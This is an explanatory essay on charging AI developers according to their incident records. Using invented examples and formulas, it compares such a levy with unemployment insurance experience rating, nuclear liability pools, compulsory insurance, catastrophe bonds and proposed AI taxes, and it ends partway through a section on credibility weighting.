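# Charging AI developers by their incident record: who would pay, and would deployment change?

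## What an experience-rated charge is and what it could do

Experience rating means setting what a payer owes from the payer's own record of some costly event. Car insurers do this with crashes, and US states do it with layoffs when they set the payroll tax that funds unemployment benefits. An experience-rated incident levy would be a compulsory charge on AI developers, the companies that build and supply AI models. A developer's rate would rise after harmful events that an authority attributes to its systems and fall after quiet years. The purpose is to make developers bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people. It is uncertain who would end up paying the levy and whether it would change what developers release.

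### Two developers

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar models at similar prices, and each takes in $2 billion a year. Each pays an annual incident levy of 0.5% of revenue, or $10 million. Then an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) running on Alder's model deletes patient records at a chain of clinics, and some treatments go wrong. The chain is the deployer (the business that put the model to use), but the authority attributes the incident to Alder. Alder's rate rises to 2% for three years, which brings its yearly bill to $40 million, while Birch still pays $10 million.

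Alder now has to pay an extra $30 million a year. It could accept a lower profit, which would put the cost on its owners, or raise its prices, which would pass the cost to customers. Or it could change what it releases, to whom and when, by withdrawing the agent from clinics, selling only to deployers that keep backups, or holding back its next model for a few more months of testing.

Alder could do some of each. Suppose it raises prices by 0.5% and loses no customers. The increase brings in $10 million, about a third of the extra charge, and profit falls by roughly $20 million. Alder might also stop selling agents to clinics that year. An economist who looked only at Alder's prices would see a small effect and miss the withdrawal.

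### Who pays and who ends up poorer

Alder is the legal payer here because it sends the money. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up poorer because of a charge, which often differs from who legally pays it. Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, explains that most economic models assume workers bear the whole of a payroll tax through lower wages, even when employers send the money, because employers can change how many people they hire far more easily than people can change whether they work. Guo also cites an old objection from the economist Daniel Hamermesh that employers would not oppose tax increases so fiercely if they could shift the entire burden onto wages.

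Pass-through is the share of each extra dollar of charge that a firm shifts to others through higher prices or lower wages. In the example above it was about a third. To pass on the whole charge, Alder would have to raise its prices by slightly more than 1.5%, because it owes the levy on the higher price too. It could also try to shift the cost to its suppliers by paying engineers less or bargaining harder over computing, but engineers who can move to Birch have little reason to agree.

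A developer's ability to raise prices to cover a charge depends on whether its competitors face the same increase. A common charge falls on all competing firms at the same rate, while a firm-specific charge falls on one firm at a rate its rivals do not pay. Alder's 2% combines the two, since Birch also pays the first 0.5 percentage points but only Alder pays the other 1.5. If Alder raises its prices to cover those 1.5 points, its customers can switch to Birch. If both rates had risen to 2%, both developers could have raised prices together, and a customer unwilling to pay would have had to buy less AI or find a supplier outside the levy.

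Suppose running the model costs Alder half of what it charges. Before the incident, it kept $990 million a year after running costs and the levy. If it absorbs the increase and leaves prices alone, it keeps $960 million. If it passes on the full increase, it earns as much on each remaining sale as before, so losing 3% of its sales costs it about $30 million. Full pass-through therefore leaves Alder worse off than absorbing the increase if more than about 3% of its business moves to Birch. A smaller price rise might be more profitable than either.

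### The unemployment insurance tax

Among the charges that economists have studied for a long time, the closest is the US unemployment insurance tax, or UI tax. States pay weekly benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and fund the benefits with a payroll tax on employers. When a former worker draws benefits, the state charges them to the old employer's account and the employer's tax rate goes up, typically for three years under one common formula, according to Duggan, Johnston and Guo (2022), in *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer*. Federal law requires states to rate employers this way, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Financing* lists the aims as steadier employment, a fair division of the costs of unemployment, and a reason for employers to supply information about who is eligible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment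 Compensation* (2026) estimates that the state taxes raised $43.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, while a federal tax that pays for administration, among other things, raised $7.2 billion. In New York, established employers pay between 1.625% and 9.425% of the first $17,600 of each worker's annual wages, according to Bloomberg Law's *N.Y. Releases 2026 Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates* (2026). For a worker who earns at least that much, a firm at the lowest rate owes $286 a year and a firm at the highest owes $1,659. Social Security and Medicare taxes are uniform across employers, but because UI tax rates vary, economists can compare firms that hire from the same pool of workers at different rates, and follow the same firm as its rate changes from year to year.

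In *The Incidence of a Firm-Varying Payroll Tax*, Anderson and Meyer (1995) split the unemployment insurance tax as Alder's rate is split, into a market-wide part and a firm-specific part. They found that workers bear most of the market-wide part, while a single firm can pass on only a small share of the difference between its own rate and the market rate.

Yearly changes in the rate may also matter. Guo suggests that employers have more difficulty passing on a tax that varies over time. One likely reason is that wages and contracts adjust slowly, and employers rarely cut pay outright. Another is that firms have little reason to leave an industry over a charge that will lapse in three years. A permanent industry-wide cost eventually drives some capacity out, and prices rise until they cover it. Alder, which expects to return to 0.5% before long, may also prefer to absorb the increase rather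 than lose customers permanently.

It is less clear how far this carries over to AI. A developer that bills by use can change its prices at short notice, so it could add a surcharge for three years and then drop it. An employer could not easily adjust wages that way. The UI evidence also does not settle how much timing matters by itself, because the tax both differs between firms and changes over time. Another complication, described by Johnston (2020) in *Unemployment-Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand*, is that rates rise most for firms that have just been through a bad period, and such firms are often short of cash. Alder might be short of cash after its incident if it were losing customers and facing lawsuits, or it might have billions in the bank.

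### Higher costs and the wish to lower them

An experience-rated charge can change a firm's behavior in two ways. The level effect is the firm's response to higher costs, and the incentive effect is what it does to lower its future rate. With the UI tax, the level effect is less hiring, since each new worker adds to the tax bill. Johnston calls this an "overhang effect" because the higher tax comes from earlier layoffs and holds back later hiring. The incentive effect is fewer layoffs, because an employer that keeps its workers keeps its low rate.

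The two effects can occur at different firms. Birch still pays 0.5%, so the levy has added nothing to its costs, but it has seen Alder's bill quadruple and has a reason to check its own agents. Alder has the higher costs, but whether it also has a reason to be more careful depends on how a second incident would affect its rate. If 2% is the ceiling, another incident might add nothing, or only prolong the high rate. Employers at the top of a state's UI schedule are in that position because, as Duggan and colleagues point out, further layoffs do not immediately raise their tax.

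For AI developers the level effect would be less deployment, and the incentive effect would be fewer incidents per unit of deployment. The number of incidents in a year is the product of the two quantities:

incidents = tasks run × incidents per task

Suppose Alder's agents run 100 million tasks a year and cause 10 incidents of varying seriousness. If the levy makes Alder sell 10% less of everything, its agents will run 90 million tasks and cause about 9 incidents, so the risk per task stays the same. If Alder instead spends money on testing and brings the count down to 6 with the same 100 million tasks, it cuts the risk per task by 40%. A selective withdrawal reduces both deployment and the average risk per task. If 5 million of the tasks are in clinics and account for 4 of the 10 incidents, leaving the clinics results in 95 million tasks and 6 incidents, which is 5% less deployment and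 40% fewer incidents.

Sales that Alder loses may go to Birch. If the 10 million tasks from the first example move there and Birch's agents fail just as often, the number of incidents in the market stays the same. It falls only if Birch is safer or if some customers give up on the task. Anderson and Meyer found a similar effect in UI, where differences in tax between firms shift a substantial amount of employment from one firm to another.

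It matters which effect a levy produces. Duggan and colleagues describe experience rating as a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes a firm count the costs it imposes on others. Such a tax is meant to produce the incentive effect, and less hiring is a side effect that hardly anyone wants. They report that a core criticism of the system is that it makes employers count the harm of a layoff but gives them no credit for the benefit of a new job. Whether less AI deployment would be good or bad is more debatable. A clinic that loses a useful scheduling agent is worse off, but someone who thinks developers release systems too quickly may see slower release as the point of the levy.

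Who pays also affects how strongly the levy encourages prevention. If Alder's customers had no alternative supplier and would pay any price without buying less, Alder could recover the whole $30 million a year from them. Its profit would then hardly depend on its rate, and the levy would give it little reason to prevent the next incident. A charge that is hard to pass on preserves that reason but does not guarantee a change in behaviour. The clinic incident costs Alder $90 million in extra levy over three years. If the testing that would have prevented it costs $120 million and prevents nothing else, a developer that considers only the levy will skip the testing and accept the risk of the extra charge.

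### No incident levy in force

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have an experience-rated incident levy on AI developers, so there is no direct evidence on whether a developer would absorb one, pass it on or change its releases. Any answer must be inferred from economic theory and from how other firms responded to other charges. Politicians have proposed charges on AI with different aims. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process, as a response to job losses.

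The closest existing law to an experience-rated charge is New York's amended RAISE Act. From January 1, 2027, it will require large frontier developers to pay a pro rata share of a new oversight office's operating expenses, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. These developers are companies with revenue of roughly $500 million a year or more that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Their share does not depend on their incident record. The Act also sets civil penalties, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the violations are failures such as not reporting an incident or making false statements, so a developer that has an incident and reports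 it properly owes nothing extra for it.

New York will, however, start to collect some of the information an incident levy would need. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Based on Davis Wright Tremaine's account, Alder's deleted patient records would probably count only if the episode amounted to a loss of control of the model that caused death or bodily injury, or if it met the Act's test for a catastrophe. That test requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

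## Proposals to charge AI developers according to risk

No bill in Congress or a state legislature appears to base a developer's charge on its record of serious incidents, though New York will soon collect such records. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several authors have proposed charges that would vary with the harm a developer is expected to cause. Members of Congress have proposed AI taxes that would apply to developers regardless of how careful they are.

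### A government fee set by survey

The proposal most like a levy is the government indemnity program in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). It would require developers to pay the government a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for any insurer. Trout says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

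The fee would reflect the expected loss from disasters a model might cause. A government agency would estimate the dollar damage from various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate their probabilities. For example, if the experts saw a 0.1% chance that a model the size of Alder's next one would cause a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $50 million.

Trout wants developers among the respondents because they know their own systems best. But they have a reason to understate the danger, and independent experts may answer carelessly. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

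Suppose the question is whether a model of a given size has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a certain disaster within five years. Everyone predicts that 25% of respondents will answer yes, and in fact 40% do. The method scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47

no: ln(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22

This can encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect more yes answers than the average respondent does, and so will expect yes to be surprisingly common. This works only if respondents trust most of the others to be honest. Trout therefore proposes that independent experts far outnumber developers, that collusion be heavily fined, and that developers be barred from polling the experts shortly before the survey.

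A developer might still give up the reward to get a lower fee. Trout suggests either making the reward much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Under the second option, Alder's answers would affect Birch's fee but not its own. Both would gain by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would have a reason to break the agreement and leave its competitor with a higher fee.

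The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed in between. An incident at Alder would affect the fee only if it changed the experts' estimates. Even then, the fee might not distinguish Alder from Birch. Trout's sample question is about "an AI trained on compute x" and does not name a developer. If every question took that form, two developers with training runs of the same size would pay nearly the same fee, however different their precautions. The fee could reward Birch for being careful only if the survey included questions about Birch or about particular safeguards.

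Trout recommends spending the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would top up the contributions under a formula that favors projects with many contributors. If four developers gave $1 million each to one project, the top-up would bring its total to $16 million. A project that received the same $4 million from a single developer would get no top-up. The industry as a whole would recover some of what it paid as research it needs.

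### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the government require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, with private insurers setting the price. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is responding to plans for licensed private auditors, such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill House members introduced in July 2026. Under those plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims.

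Insurers would charge developers different premiums and reset them each year, based on factors they can observe before any loss, such as a model's training compute, its safety test results and how widely the developer deploys it. They would reassess a developer during the year if it began a new frontier training run, if a model showed capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, or if the developer decided to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then copy and run). The existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

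Weil's examples of events that trigger a new assessment do not include incidents. If Alder were liable, its insurer would pay for the clinic's losses and would probably ask for a higher premium at the next renewal. The premium under Weil's proposal could therefore depend partly on past incidents, but the insurer would decide how much weight to give them.

In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also argues for compulsory insurance. Developers alone would be liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to do less, which would be a level effect with almost no incentive effect.

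Liability insurance covers only harms for which a court could hold someone responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this approach works poorly for diffuse harms and harms with no identifiable chain of causes. An incident levy would not require a successful lawsuit, but an authority would still have to attribute the incident to a developer.

Some plans would add shared funds to private insurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers:

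1. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance.
2. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe.
3. The federal government would back reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the most extreme events.

The split between the tiers would determine how closely a developer's costs followed its own conduct. Insurers in the first tier could charge Alder more than Birch. Birch would bear part of any losses that moved to the pool, unless the pool also charged members according to risk.

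Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes compulsory pools for finance, health care and human resources, modeled on the mutual clubs through which shipowners insure one another. Companies that supply or deploy AI systems would contribute according to the scale of deployment and safety practices such as bias audits. A pool would pay victims without making them prove fault, then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm.

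That last step ties a payment to a particular firm's incident more directly than the other proposals do. If Alder had hidden a known flaw in its agent, the health care pool could bill Alder for the clinic patients' compensation. An experience-rated levy would instead raise Alder's rate for several years, whether or not anyone showed that the firm had been negligent.

### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Weil and his co-author Reti also propose selling the risk of an AI catastrophe to investors. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it as collateral, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go toward the damage.

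The coupon would consist of a base rate and a surcharge tied to an index of each developer's safety practices. It would therefore differ between firms and move over time, but it would follow audits and safety tests rather than a count of incidents. The article estimates the total cost by assuming a yearly expected loss of 2% of the collateral and a further return to investors of four to six times that amount:

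2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The payout trigger also affects incentives. A bond could pay when a court awards damages against its sponsor, which is accurate but slow. It could instead pay when AI losses across the industry exceed a threshold. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's failure over the others. The article acknowledges that this could weaken the incentive to be safe, and suggests that the safety-linked surcharge would partly offset this.

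In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are cautious about how much catastrophe bonds could do. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors also know much less about frontier AI than developers do, so someone would still have to carry out a costly risk assessment before selling a bond.

### What nuclear operators owe one another

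US nuclear companies must already help pay for accidents at other companies' plants. According to Trout and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the third layer. The industry pays its share through retrospective assessments, which are bills sent to the operator of every licensed reactor after an accident at any of them.

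Suppose there are 100 reactors with equal assessments, and an accident costs $6.5 billion more than the first layer covers. Each reactor's owner then owes $65 million for it. The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more toward this layer than the owner of a reactor with a perfect record, so the assessment is not experience-rated, even though an accident triggers it.

The difference affects the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and lowers expected losses in the industry's layer by $10 million. An operator with one reactor out of 100 would save only $100,000 in expected assessments, so this layer alone would give it no reason to pay for the measure. If five AI developers shared the losses equally, each would save $2 million, more than the measure costs. A common charge can therefore encourage care when very few firms share it, though less than a charge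 that falls entirely on the firm responsible.

Sharing the bill also gives each company an interest in how its competitors behave. Trout's liability paper describes how the nuclear industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator the warnings that the utility had ignored.

Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports. But according to Trout's indemnity paper, the government's fee for its own indemnity was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so the only way to lower it was to design a smaller plant.

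The scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI catastrophes. But its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator. A defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and the law would have to define when those losses counted as a single event.

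### Taxes that ignore a developer's record

The AI taxes before Congress in 2026 have purposes other than charging developers according to risk. According to Osmonbekov, the token tax bill, H.R. 10044, would charge companies 2% of the value of the tokens their models process or 3% of revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliates, whichever is higher. These rates apply when unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise as unemployment does. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking for work. The money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

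If all of Alder's $2 billion in revenue came from AI services, it would owe at least $60 million a year under this bill, more than the $40 million it owed under the hypothetical incident levy after the clinic incident. But Birch would owe the same, and neither could lower its rate by preventing incidents.

Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would draw on new taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time, and would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Roll Call also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, leaving the government with a 50% stake. Both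 proposals would base the amount owed on a company's size or success rather than the harm it had caused.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists local, state and federal ideas, including a layoff tax on employers, but no charge on AI developers for incidents. Such a charge might be easier to pass if it were written as a tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through the budget process, while many other AI bills would need more votes in the Senate.

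The table compares the main designs. Only the recovery of money from members of Afroze's pools depends directly on a firm's own past incident.

| Charge | Who pays | Does it differ between firms? | What changes it over time | Incidents or predicted risk? | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity fee | Developers above a compute threshold | Mainly by size of training run | New survey results | Predicted risk | Government, then safety research |
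| Mandatory liability insurance | Frontier developers | Yes | Yearly renewal and major changes | Mainly predicted risk | Insurers, which pay claims |
| Three-tier scheme | Frontier developers, with federal backing | Possibly, through private premiums | Insurers' prices | Probably predicted risk | Insurers and an industry pool |
| Sector pools | AI suppliers and deployers | Yes | Scale and safety practices | Predicted risk, plus recovery from members at fault | Pools, which pay victims |
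| Catastrophe bonds | Developers that issue them | Yes | Safety index | Predicted risk | Investors |
| Price-Anderson industry layer | All reactor operators | Not by safety record | An accident at any reactor | Incidents, including other firms' | Accident victims |
| Token tax bill | AI companies | Same rates for all | Unemployment | Neither | Job programs |
| AI Horizon Fund | Large technology companies | By revenue, AI use and profit | Revenue, AI use and profit | Neither | Worker programs and benefits |

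### Can insurers price one developer's risk?

Most risk-based designs require someone to predict how much harm a particular developer will cause. Many insurers currently prefer not to make that prediction. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer might not use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

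These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Developers can buy some cover, but not much compared with the claims they face. CSIS puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to about $300 million and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Specialist AI policies for other companies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. The catastrophe bonds might provide $500 million of cover for five developers together, a third of that settlement.

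The objection to Weil's plan is that insurers lack the information to set a fair premium for each developer. Few losses are on record, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement. Insurers also cannot see how a company runs its systems, and they may have no access to the most powerful models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

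Weil replies that insurers can offer a price they are willing to commit to without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, and can set it high where evidence is weak. Insurers covered satellites before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. A surcharge for uncertainty would also give developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate. Weil accepts that his argument applies only to harms private capital can pay for, since an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to price it correctly. His article with Reti had taken a stricter view of those extreme risks, arguing that underwriting requires a stable record of past damage.

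Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could partly make up for missing loss data by testing each system in simulations of its real work and using the failure rate instead. Two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their safeguards, and industry averages would hide the difference.

Weil's examples show that insurers will sell cover for a new risk, but they are weaker evidence that insurers will charge dangerous firms more than safe ones. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout and colleagues cite a more encouraging survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But firms that buy cyber insurance may have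 had better security to begin with.

If insurers cannot tell whether Alder or Birch is riskier, they will probably add a similar margin for uncertainty to both premiums. Insurance meant to charge each developer for its own risk would then charge both largely the same amount. A levy based on past incidents would not need a forecast, although a short record would cause other problems.

### What the authors expect about the cost

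These proposals cover whether developers can afford a charge in more detail than who would end up poorer. Weil argues that an industry that can raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. If a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford its premium, he considers that "the system working". He therefore expects the charge to change what some developers do, and welcomes that change. Weil and Reti compare their $10 million yearly coupon with the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading developers already spend on safety research and compliance.

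A company that can afford a charge may still pass it on to customers. Trout's liability paper mentions an earlier argument for holding developers or manufacturers liable because they are better able to "absorb or spread costs", but customers would pay more only if the costs were spread to them. Neither Trout's two 2024 papers nor Weil's two articles estimate how much of a charge would reach customers.

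Sponsors of the token tax speak of giving workers a share of AI companies' profits, which suggests that they expect the owners to pay. But all AI companies would face the tax, so they might pass much of it on to customers. Faivre and Cen list uncertainty about who ultimately bears the tax among the limitations of AI taxes, and warn that a badly designed one could burden people it was not meant to tax.

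CSIS describes how contracts can also shift costs. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but much of the remaining risk falls on the deployer. Large deployers can absorb that risk or pass it to their own customers, while small ones may be unable to do either. A developer could try to pass on an incident levy in the same way. Unless the law prevented it, Alder could add a clause requiring the clinic chain to reimburse it for any increase in the levy caused by an incident at the chain's clinics. The chain would then bear the cost even if Alder never raised its prices.

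## How a firm's rate is calculated from its record

An authority that charged developers by their incident record would need a formula to convert that record into a rate. US states have used similar formulas for decades to set employers' unemployment insurance (UI) tax rates, and Florida's is short enough to follow step by step.

### Florida's formula

Florida starts with a firm's benefit ratio. This is the total of unemployment benefits charged to the firm over three years, divided by its taxable payroll over the same three years. As Johnston sets it out, the tax rate is then

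rate = min(a + (1 + λ) × benefit ratio, 5.4%)

where "min" means the lower of the two figures, so 5.4% is normally the ceiling.

The state resets a and λ every year to cover costs that the firms' own ratios don't capture. Some benefits are not charged to any employer's account, some firms cost the fund more than the maximum rate of 5.4% can recover, and the fund may need rebuilding after a recession. The Florida Department of Revenue's *Reemployment Tax Rate Information* describes two adjustments that cover these costs. The first, which corresponds to λ, raises the rates of firms with recent benefit charges in proportion to those charges. The second, which corresponds to a, adds the same amount to the rate of every rated firm below the maximum.

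Taxable payroll includes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who all earn more than that, and its former workers drew $42,000 in benefits over three years. If a is 0.2% and λ is 0.5 (both invented), then

benefit ratio = $42,000 / (3 × $700,000) = 2%

rate = 0.2% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.2%

The firm owes $22,400 a year, or $224 per worker. Florida's tax in 2026 ranges from $7 to $378 per worker. Wages above $7,000 are not taxed, so the tax is close to a fixed fee for each job. At the top rate, it is 1.9% of a $20,000 salary and less than 0.2% of a $200,000 one.

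A new firm has no record to rate, so it pays 2.7%, or up to $189 per worker, for its first 10 quarters. Some states vary the starting rate by industry. In North Dakota, new construction firms pay 9.67% of the first $46,600 of each worker's wages, while other new firms pay 1%, according to Job Service North Dakota's *2026 Unemployment Insurance Tax Rate Schedules*. Established firms with the worst records also pay 9.67%. An AI levy could start a company that sells autonomous agents at a higher rate than one that sells a translation tool.

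The state also has to decide which benefits count against a firm. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), an employer can avoid the charge if it fired the worker for misconduct, if the worker failed a probation of up to 90 days, or if a declared natural disaster caused the job loss. When a worker had several recent employers, Florida divides the charge among them according to the wages each paid. In *Alternative Methods of Experience Rating Unemployment Insurance Employer Taxes*, Miller and Pavosevich (2019) estimate that 38% of claimants in 2016 had more than one employer in the period that counts, and call the states' ways of choosing among them somewhat arbitrary.

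An incident levy would need similar rules. The authority would have to decide whether Alder pays in full for the deleted patient records if the clinic chain ignored instructions to keep backups, or if another company's software passed the agent a faulty command. It might also exempt incidents during small trials, as Florida exempts dismissals during probation. That would encourage developers to try new models on a few users first, but also to call ordinary releases trials.

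### What one more dollar of harm costs

The marginal charge is the extra amount a firm will eventually pay for one more dollar of recorded harm. In the example above, another $1,000 in benefits raises the firm's tax by $500 a year for three years. The firm pays $1,500 in all, so the marginal charge is 1.5 before interest. Paying later is cheaper, however, and economists usually allow for this:

marginal charge = slope × (1 − (1 + i)^−T) / (T × i)

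Here the slope is how fast the rate rises with the benefit ratio, T is the number of years in the record, and i is the interest rate. With a slope of 1.5, three years and 10% interest, the marginal charge is about 1.24. With a slope of 1, it would be 0.83, so the firm would bear 83 cents of each dollar.

As with Alder's 2% ceiling, a firm at the cap pays nothing more for a further event unless that event keeps it there for longer. In the example, the firm reaches 5.4% when its former workers have drawn $72,800 over three years. That is 14 layoffs at $5,200 each, the average cost Johnston gives for 2012. The state spreads the unpaid cost of any further layoffs over other employers. A firm can reach the cap much sooner than this. Johnston calculates that in 2012 a firm could go from the lowest rate to the highest by laying off 4.4% of its workers in one year, which implies a λ far above 0.5.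 Near the cap, the penalty for laying off 1% of the workforce ranged from 1.8 percentage points to nothing.

Miller and Pavosevich report that in states using benefit ratios, about 55% of employers have paid the minimum rate since 2009, because most firms have no layoffs in most good years. They argue that this defeats the purpose of individual rates. But a firm paying the minimum may still have a reason to avoid its first layoff if that layoff would raise its rate. If serious AI incidents are rare, most developers would probably pay the minimum too, and the levy would look like a uniform tax until an incident occurred.

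The marginal charge can vary widely under one kind of tax, as it did in Washington State. From 1972 through 1984, every employer there paid the same rate, so the marginal charge was zero. The state brought back experience rating in 1985, and the average marginal charge that year was 0.446. It peaked at 1.585 in 1993 and fell to 0.889 by 1997. These averages count the marginal charge as zero for firms at the minimum and maximum rates, so some firms between those rates faced a charge above 1.585 in 1993.

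A charge above 1 was possible because Washington assigned a fixed share of the state's taxable payroll to each tax bracket. When firms' records were close together, a small difference could move a firm into another bracket. This method would be awkward for a levy on a handful of AI developers, since Alder's rate could rise just because Birch's record had improved.

### The same formula for an AI developer

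For an incident levy, recorded incident costs would take the place of benefits, and revenue could take the place of payroll:

rate = min(a + (1 + λ) × incident cost over three years / revenue over three years, cap)

Alder's rise from 0.5% to 2% fits this formula. If a is 0.5%, λ is zero, and the authority values the clinic incident at $90 million, the incident adds $90 million / $6 billion, or 1.5 percentage points. Alder then pays an extra $30 million a year for three years, which totals $90 million.

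This result depends on revenue staying steady. In a larger hypothetical example, a developer has a $350 million incident, and a and λ are both zero. If its revenue stays at $20 billion a year, the incident adds 0.58 percentage points to its rate. It then pays about $117 million a year for three years, which again repays the cost of the incident once.

Now suppose revenue had been $5 billion, $10 billion and then $20 billion in the year of the incident, and keeps doubling:

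| Year after incident | Revenue in the three-year record | Rate | Revenue that year | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 billion | 1% | $40 billion | $400 million |
| 2 | $70 billion | 0.5% | $80 billion | $400 million |
| 3 | $140 billion | 0.25% | $160 billion | $400 million |

The firm pays $1.2 billion, about 3.4 times the cost of the incident. The formula sets the rate on the firm's smaller past revenue and then applies it to its larger current revenue. If revenue multiplies by g each year, the total payment as a multiple of the cost is

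3g³ / (g² + g + 1)

A developer with steady revenue would repay the harm from an incident in full, and one whose revenue triples every year would repay 6.2 times the harm. If customers leave after the incident and revenue halves every year, the developer would repay only 0.21 times the harm.

Doubling is slow compared with the largest developers' recent growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since each company reached $1 billion, OpenAI's revenue has multiplied by about 3.4 each year and Anthropic's by about 10. Such growth is unlikely to last through a three-year rating period, since a firm with $20 billion in revenue would pass $500 billion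 after tripling three times. But even a year or two of it would raise the charge well above the cost of the incident.

Whether this is an overcharge depends on what the levy is for. The $1.2 billion is far too much as repayment for past harm, but it is more reasonable as a forecast, because a developer that causes the same harm per dollar of sales will cause more harm as it grows. The burden relative to the firm's size is also the same in both examples. The three yearly rates add up to 1.75% whether revenue is steady or doubling, and $350 million was 1.75% of revenue in the year of the incident.

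To make developers repay each incident only once, an authority could keep a running account for each developer. Most states do something like this for the UI tax. They calculate a firm's reserve ratio by taking everything it has ever paid in, subtracting all the benefits ever charged to it, and dividing the result by its average taxable payroll. After the $350 million incident, the developer could pay a higher rate only until its account had recovered.

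Miller and Pavosevich criticize reserve ratios because payments and layoffs from long ago may be a poor guide to a firm's present risk. They also point out that growth can raise a firm's rate. If Alder had a $100 million balance and $2 billion in revenue, its reserve ratio would be 5%. Doubling its sales would eventually cut the ratio to 2.5%, and Alder could move to a higher rate without an incident.

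### Telling a bad record from bad luck

A developer with several incidents in one year may be careless or unlucky. Actuaries deal with this by giving the firm's own record a credibility weight, Z, between 0 and 1:

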